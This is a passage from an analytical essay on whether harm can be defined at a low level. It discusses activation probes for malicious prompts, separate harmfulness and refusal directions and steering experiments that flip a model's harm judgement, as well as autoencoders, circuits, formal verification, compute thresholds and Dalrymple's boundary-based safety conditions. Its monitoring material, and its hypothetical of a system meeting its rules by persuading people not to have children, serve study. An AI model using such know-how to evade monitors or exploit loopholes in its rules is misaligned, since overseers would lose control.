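### Asking the model to classify

The probes discussed so far read activations from a model that was only processing a request. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction after the request that told the model to begin its response by stating whether the input was malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the added text, so the answer the user received stayed the same. The study builds on work by Tillman and Mossing, who tried such instructions on GPT-4o.

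David and Fomin used 13 collections of prompts and tested each probe on a collection it hadn't been trained on. The instruction raised AUROC by up to about 0.04 on average, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. A natural explanation is that the model works out whether the request is malicious because it was asked to. If so, an instruction that doesn't mention malice should help less. To test this, David and Fomin tried other endings of similar length, including one that asked the model to classify the input as "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing.

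| Text added after the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the meaningful ones. So most of the improvement in ranking seems to depend on asking the model for a classification of some kind, and can't depend on asking about malice. Such a request may make the model's activations at that point reflect whatever is most distinctive about the input, which in these collections is often whether it is an attack. On Gemma, the instruction also made the differences between harmful and harmless prompts more similar across sources, so a probe trained on some sources worked better on another.

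Naming the categories did help when the threshold was strict enough that only 1 per cent of harmless prompts caused a false alarm. So the model may compute part of the category because the instruction names it, but the evidence for this is much noisier. Qwen gained little from any ending, perhaps because its probe was already close to the maximum.

David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harm itself, since the probes could still be responding to the style of the prompts. Their result also complicates the idea of specifying harm as a condition on activations, because the same request gives different activations, and a more or less accurate probe, depending on an English sentence that an engineer adds. The condition would have to include that sentence, which in the most precise version contains the word "malicious".

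### Harmfulness and refusal

Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, so a probe might also respond to signs that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) that the two can be told apart. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers.

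When a model wrongly complied with a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful requests it had refused, but at the end of the whole prompt they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect whether a request is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles.

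To test what the directions do, the researchers changed a model's activations and checked how its answers changed. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed it to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction instead did not. For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

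This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the direction affects what the model does. A classifier can detect a pattern in the activations that the model never uses. But cakes and bombs differ in topic as well as harmfulness. Adding a direction that represented "dangerous subject" could also make a model answer that a cake might cause harm. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the test on matched pairs like Schwarz's.

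The harmfulness direction may also vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, according to the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. That makes sense if a model learns many kinds of harm but only one way of refusing. If the harmfulness direction does vary, a single direction for all harm would be an average of several and could fit some kinds of harm poorly.

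*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the relation between a model's harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and close to perpendicular by layer 27. The researchers also computed both directions from the model's replies. In the late layers, each stayed close to the matching direction computed from the prompt. They found this structure in five families of models, so it is probably not specific to one design.

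But the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions isn't permanent. When Chua and colleagues retrained models to respond to harmfulness and refusal together, the two directions moved closer in the layers they had targeted. A developer can therefore change what a direction at a given layer represents without changing which requests are harmful. The researchers' original directions also came from comparing 300 harmful prompts with 300 ordinary ones. The same kind of broad comparison gave Schwarz probes that blocked legitimate work, so "harmfulness direction" may be a stronger name than the comparison supports.

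### Searching for a feature of harm

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It needs only the activations, whereas a probe also needs labels supplied by people or models. Researchers hoped that the features would correspond to the concepts a model uses. If one of them corresponded to harm, it would be a more convincing low-level counterpart than a direction fitted to labels, because the network would have learned it without being trained to detect harm.

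In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such features in a Gemma model by trying to detect harmful intent. No single feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

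Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be one of the model's basic concepts, in which case the linear probe works by combining many others. Or the model may have the concept, but the autoencoder failed to find it. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, so although nobody has found a concept of harm with an autoencoder, this doesn't show that models lack one.

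Surprisingly, the linear probes were nearly perfect even on new datasets, where Wang and colleagues' probes had become much less accurate. The training data may explain the difference. Smith and colleagues had removed formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, some of which the autoencoder had helped them notice. They had also made harmful requests harmless by adding an instruction, such as to count the words in the text. A probe that reacted only to dangerous phrases would have failed on these examples during training. As with Schwarz's matched labels, the probe improved because people had anticipated a shortcut and added training examples on which it failed.

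Other comparisons are less one-sided but don't favour autoencoders either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model represents a question as answerable. Plain probes beat autoencoder features on familiar data, but both were unreliable on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that the features sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such tests mostly used clean labels and data similar to the training examples, and so may underestimate autoencoders. That could be true of some tests, but Smith and colleagues tested on new data, and the autoencoder features did worst there.

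### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

A direction or a feature is only part of a network. To explain how a network recognises something, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected units that produces the behaviour on its own. They then look for the algorithm the circuit carries out. If there were exactly one circuit for recognising harm, it would be a natural candidate for a definition of harm.

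Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether such explanations are unique. They chose a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. It computed XOR, a function of two bits that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be computed in different ways that give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. One way is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round.

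Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

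These are toy networks, and training one on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different. They also describe the pragmatic reply that an explanation can be useful for predicting and controlling a network even if it isn't the only one. This reply works well for detection, where any circuit that gives the right answers will do. It helps less with a definition, because someone who wanted to define recognising harm in terms of one circuit would have to choose among many equally good ones, with no basis in the network for preferring any of them.

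The mechanism can also vary between models, much as pain might vary between species. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to estimate whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They applied it to models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this. On a scale where 1 means the test can't distinguish two models, pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, depending on the family, and pairs from different families averaged 0.13.

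### When the translation does the work

Researchers often use causal abstraction to test an explanation of how a network works. They choose a map from the network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. They then run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The result depends on which maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof's most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself.

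In the experiments, which went further than the theorem, unrestricted maps matched an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary to language models with random weights. The match was 100 per cent accurate, even though these models had learned nothing. With such maps, one can find algorithms in networks as easily as Putnam's method found programs in a rock. Maps limited to rotating or reflecting the activations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

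Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. The map may amount to memorising every input, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

A similar warning applies to probes, because a large enough table could pair each set of activations with the correct label as long as the network gives every request different activations. By that standard, even an untrained network would contain a representation of harm. Restricting probes to weighted sums of activations removes most of this freedom, so a linear probe's success is more informative than a complicated one's. But with 4,096 activations, a linear probe can still usually fit any labels on 200 requests, including random ones, so only its results on new requests count as evidence. The restriction also assumes that models represent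 the relevant information linearly, and some research suggests that they don't always do so.

### Is a direction a definition?

Suppose researchers someday find a direction that passes every test. It separates matched pairs better than any word count, persists in successor models, and changes only a model's judgements about harm when added to its activations. They might want to call this direction a definition of harm.

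A defender could compare finding the direction to discovering that water is H₂O. People first identified water by its look and taste, but now that we know its composition, we don't count a clear, tasteless liquid made of something else as water. Similarly, the defender might argue, people's labels only help us find the direction, and we can then use it to correct the labels.

But the structure chemists discovered is in the water itself and explains how water behaves. The direction is in the language model, while the harm happens to a patient or a pensioner elsewhere. When Schwarz's probe for Llama blocked nearly all the harmless requests, it misclassified them. If a probe's output conflicted with a doctor's judgment about whether a dose had hurt someone, investigators would examine the patient to settle the question.

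A probe can still lead people to correct a label. If it gives a high score to a request labelled harmless, a reviewer may look again and notice a danger that everyone had missed. The reviewer would change the label because of that danger, and would keep the label if an alarming word had caused the high score.

A direction could more plausibly define something narrower, the condition under which a particular model treats a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' cake experiment supports this kind of claim, because changing the activations changed the model's answer to the same request. Such a condition would be low-level, and it would describe the model accurately even if the model was wrong about what is harmful.

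## What can be specified at a low level in place of harm?

Even if nobody can write a low-level condition for harm, engineers can enforce a different condition that a machine can check and that prevents some harm. The dose limit on an insulin pump is an example. Such a condition will miss some harms and forbid some harmless acts, so its value depends on which ones.

### Memory safety

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the parts of memory it has set aside for the data it is using. Suppose a pump's controller keeps the last 100 glucose readings at addresses 1000 to 1099 and the maximum dose, 25 units, at address 1100. Because of a programming mistake, it writes a new reading of 180 to address 1100 instead of replacing the oldest reading. The pump will now accept any dose up to 180 units.

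If we number the readings from 0, the program broke the condition 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 99, where *i* is the number of the reading it tried to store. A complete definition also has to cover memory that the program has released for other uses, but it still refers only to addresses and the memory the program has set aside. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by an engineer who proves software correct, explains that when a program in the language C reads the 101st element of a list of 100, the rules of C allow the program to do anything. The compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, may even remove safety checks that the programmer wrote.

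Memory safety can be defined at this level because it depends only on the machine. If the pump's controller stayed within its own memory, it was memory-safe during all three identical deliveries, even though no predicate on its bits could pick out the harmful one.

Memory safety is still undecidable, like the properties that Rice's theorem covers, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is memory-safe. Programmers can instead make a program check that *i* is in range before each access, or prove that a particular program never goes out of range.

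### Proofs about real software

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run software on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into statements about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

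EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. Each proof shows that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). A separate program, Rocq, checked every step. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

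The work produced about 180 million lines of proof and took a few weeks. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow, like the one caused by the pump's 101st reading.

Memory-safe software can still do harm, because a program can write a wrong number to memory it is allowed to use. If a drug pump's program adds a correction to the dose instead of subtracting it, the program will run without crashing and may kill the patient. Programmers call such mistakes logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated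 tools detect. Memory safety also doesn't prevent harm from software that works as a criminal intended. Yet it forbids some harmless acts, such as reading one number past the end of a list and then ignoring it.

A proof can cover more than crashes if someone first writes down what the software should do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code. A computer checked these lines, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure". The proofs therefore connect machine code to a property that users care about, but that property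 doesn't separate harmful uses from harmless ones, since it protects a blackmailer's messages to an accomplice as well as a patient's messages to a doctor.

### Can the specification leave people out?

A mistake in a specification can make a proof worthless, and a specification of human welfare would be long and easy to get wrong. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* offers some hope by arguing that proving more of a system correct can reduce how much people have to take on trust.

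The essay's author built a light-bulb controller with one proof that covered the program, the compiler and the processor. The proof needed intermediate descriptions of the programming language and the processor's instructions. If the program and the compiler had relied on incompatible descriptions of the language, the proof would have failed. Any remaining mistakes in the intermediate descriptions could not affect the final theorem. People therefore had to check only the top description, of what the bulb should do, and the bottom one, of how the hardware behaves.

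One could try to treat people the same way as the programming language. The top-level specification would state a goal that didn't mention people, and the AI would build a model of them only because it needed one to reach the goal. Nobody would have to formalise human welfare, and if a mistake in the model threatened the goal, the proof would fail.

But a mistake about people can matter even if it doesn't threaten the goal. Engineers can ignore a harmless error in their description of a programming language because they care about the bulb, not the language. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* acknowledges that intermediate descriptions may still be flawed in ways the theorem doesn't cover. If the theorem is about generating electricity, a power station could meet its specification while its smoke poisoned the neighbours.

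The author's next project, a garage-door opener, comes with a proof that only the holder of a secret digital key can open or close the door over the internet. The specification doesn't mention the owner, but it usually protects the owner, who is normally the only person with the key. It still holds if a burglar steals the key and opens the door, or if the owner loses the key and can't open it. So a specification can be useful without mentioning people, but whoever writes it has to know which condition will protect them.

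### Limiting what a machine can do

Young, whose theorem about incomplete specifications of harm came up earlier, proposes "hardware-based alignment". Engineers would limit a machine's speed, force and reach with physical parts that work whatever the software does, instead of specifying what the machine should do. A circuit breaker works this way, tripping when the current is too high.

Young's other reason for this approach is that software can't reliably check its own understanding of its instructions. If 30 words in an instruction each have two possible meanings, there are about a billion ways to read it. Young proved that deciding whether any reading satisfies a set of constraints is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary instructions are hard to interpret.

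For the insulin pump, a physical limit might be a part that prevents it from delivering more than 10 units in any 60 minutes. A limit for each clock hour would not be enough, because the pump could deliver 10 units at 2:59 and another 10 at 3:01. The physical limit would stop many overdoses even if an attacker had rewritten all the software.

The cap would still let the pump deliver 8 units of insulin in an hour, which could kill a small child, and 80 units over an eight-hour night. It would not prevent the pump from delivering nothing, which can also kill. It would also block a dose of 20 units for an adult who needed it after a large meal. Filling a new tube uses 15 to 30 units, so it would take hours under the cap, although no insulin reaches anyone while the tube is detached.

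Young asks whether physical limits could reduce the uncertainty that software has to deal with. In the pump example, the three identical deliveries left about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether any given one was lethal. A cap that made it impossible to deliver a lethal dose would reduce this uncertainty to zero. But the patient with dangerously high blood sugar would then die, because the pump could not deliver the dose they needed.

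Physical limits also restrict only what a machine does directly. A capped pump could still display a message telling the patient to inject another 20 units by hand. Young intends the proposal for robots and other machines with bodies, and limiting force would not stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have used a low-level quantity, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, as a stand-in for the model's risk. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers may exceed these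 thresholds, but they then take on duties such as reporting serious incidents.

Developers can estimate the number for a typical language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the 6 is the number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, though the two models would probably be almost equally dangerous.

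A threshold misses harm from small models, such as one adapted to write convincing scam messages. It also doesn't account for better training methods, which let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. And it places duties on developers of large models even if nobody ever misuses those models.

The EU's law has ways to correct some of these mistakes. Its threshold covers only general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a huge weather model. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. To make these corrections, officials have to judge what a model can do and what effects it might have, which they can't do by counting operations.

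A cloud company that rents out chips can calculate an upper limit on the computation a customer did with them. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips can't have performed more than about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The customer may have passed the EU's threshold but can't have reached California's on those chips alone. The company can't rule out that the customer also rented chips elsewhere.

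Power use and network traffic can also help distinguish training from answering users' requests. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the work of answering requests rises and falls over the day. A customer could disguise some of these signs to hide a training run.

Inferring what the computation is for is much harder. Chips multiply the same kinds of number tables whether a model is learning about medicines or poisons. A program that designs drugs may subtract points for toxicity, and if someone changes that minus sign to a plus, it will search for toxic molecules instead, with almost exactly the same work for the chips. The cloud company could learn more by reading the customer's code and data or asking who the customer is, but that requires much more than measuring the chips.

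### Protecting boundaries

Some AI safety researchers have looked for a stand-in for harm that is closer to ordinary morality, such as a rule against crossing other agents' boundaries. A boundary might be a person's skin, a garden fence or a computer network's firewall. *Safety First*, an essay that collects statements by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, reports that he would describe boundaries using Markov blankets.

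A Markov blanket is a set of variables that forms a boundary between an inside and an outside. Once we know the state of the boundary, the outside gives us no further information about the inside, which is the same mediation condition that a natural latent meets. The condition contains no moral terms, so a machine could in principle search a physical model of the world for such boundaries. A knife wound would break the separation between the organs and the outside world, because things outside could then affect the organs without going through the skin.

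But a surgeon's scalpel breaks the separation in the same way, so a rule against crossing boundaries would forbid surgery that a patient had agreed to. It would also forbid insulin pumps, whose tubes go under the skin. Fraud, by contrast, may cross no boundary. When a scammer phones a pensioner and persuades them to transfer their savings, the words reach the pensioner through the ears, as in any conversation, and the bank receives a valid instruction from its customer.

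An exception for consent would allow the surgery, but someone would have to define consent. If agreeing is enough, the pensioner consented to the transfer. If the agreement has to be free and informed, a machine has to find out what the pensioner believed and whether the caller lied. The exception would also have to cover unconscious patients, who can't agree to anything.

Dalrymple accepts that the rule would miss some harms. In the passages collected in *Safety First*, Dalrymple expects a system based on boundaries to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and treatment would have to cross it.

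### Dalrymple's hypothesis

These gaps may be acceptable if the aim is only to prevent a catastrophe. Dalrymple's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that, in a formal model of the world, there is a set of features that people can understand and that describe possible courses of events over a limited time. Each feature has a value of 0 or less. According to the hypothesis, humanity will very probably survive if all the values are close to 0, and it is feasible to keep them there with technology within scientific reach.

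Dalrymple's example is that one can protect people's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound level below 80 decibels. If *L* is the loudest level that occurs, we could write this as a feature:

f = min(0, 80 − L)

*f* is 0 at 75 decibels and −15 at 95 decibels. The feature does not detect hearing loss from infections, and keeping it at 0 would rule out a typical smoke alarm, which produces about 85 decibels. Even so, a machine that did this would prevent most hearing damage from noise.

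The hypothesis therefore doesn't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple is looking for a condition that demands much less than everything people would want on reflection but still rules out killing everyone. The condition also only has to work temporarily. *Safety First* reports that Dalrymple is optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, but warns that relying on them for decades could be risky.

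*Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Dalrymple is known online as davidad) explains how an AI system would use the conditions. Researchers would write the world model and the conditions in a formal language and train a system to find a strategy, much as they would train one to play chess. They would then prove that the strategy meets the conditions and examine it with other safety methods before using it.

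*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to the complete rules that a formal proof needs. Even with such rules, it would be hard to measure the state of the world accurately enough. This objection is serious for a proof about pandemics, which depend on how a new virus spreads and how people behave. It is weaker for the sound limit, because engineers can cap a loudspeaker's output with a safety margin and don't need a model of the listener's body. Dalrymple's hypothesis requires only a high probability of safety, but that probability is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

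Stricter conditions wouldn't necessarily be safer. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that a rule against ever causing harm might prohibit an AI from doing anything, since every action affects many later events, some of which will probably involve harm. D'Alessandro also argues that AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology, the view that morality consists largely of duties and prohibitions, need not be especially safe.

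Part of the danger comes from giving harms more weight than benefits. If a unit of harm counts ten times as much as a unit of benefit, a life with 80 units of happiness and 10 of suffering has a value of 80 − 100 = −20. A machine following this rule would rate that life as worse than never being born, although most people would be glad to have it.

Dalrymple's features don't weigh harms against benefits, but they have a related problem. Since no feature can be higher than 0, a world without people could score as well as one full of happy people. Killing everyone would cross their boundaries, but a system could reach the same result without doing so by persuading people not to have children. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* argues that no finite set of rules would ensure humanity's survival, and that following a rule such as respecting boundaries could lead to a dystopia.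 This is too strong as a general claim, because a designer could add a feature for the size of the population, though only if they thought of this case first. A fall in births would hardly matter during the few weeks Dalrymple has in mind, but if the system ran for 150 years, humanity could die out without any boundary violations.
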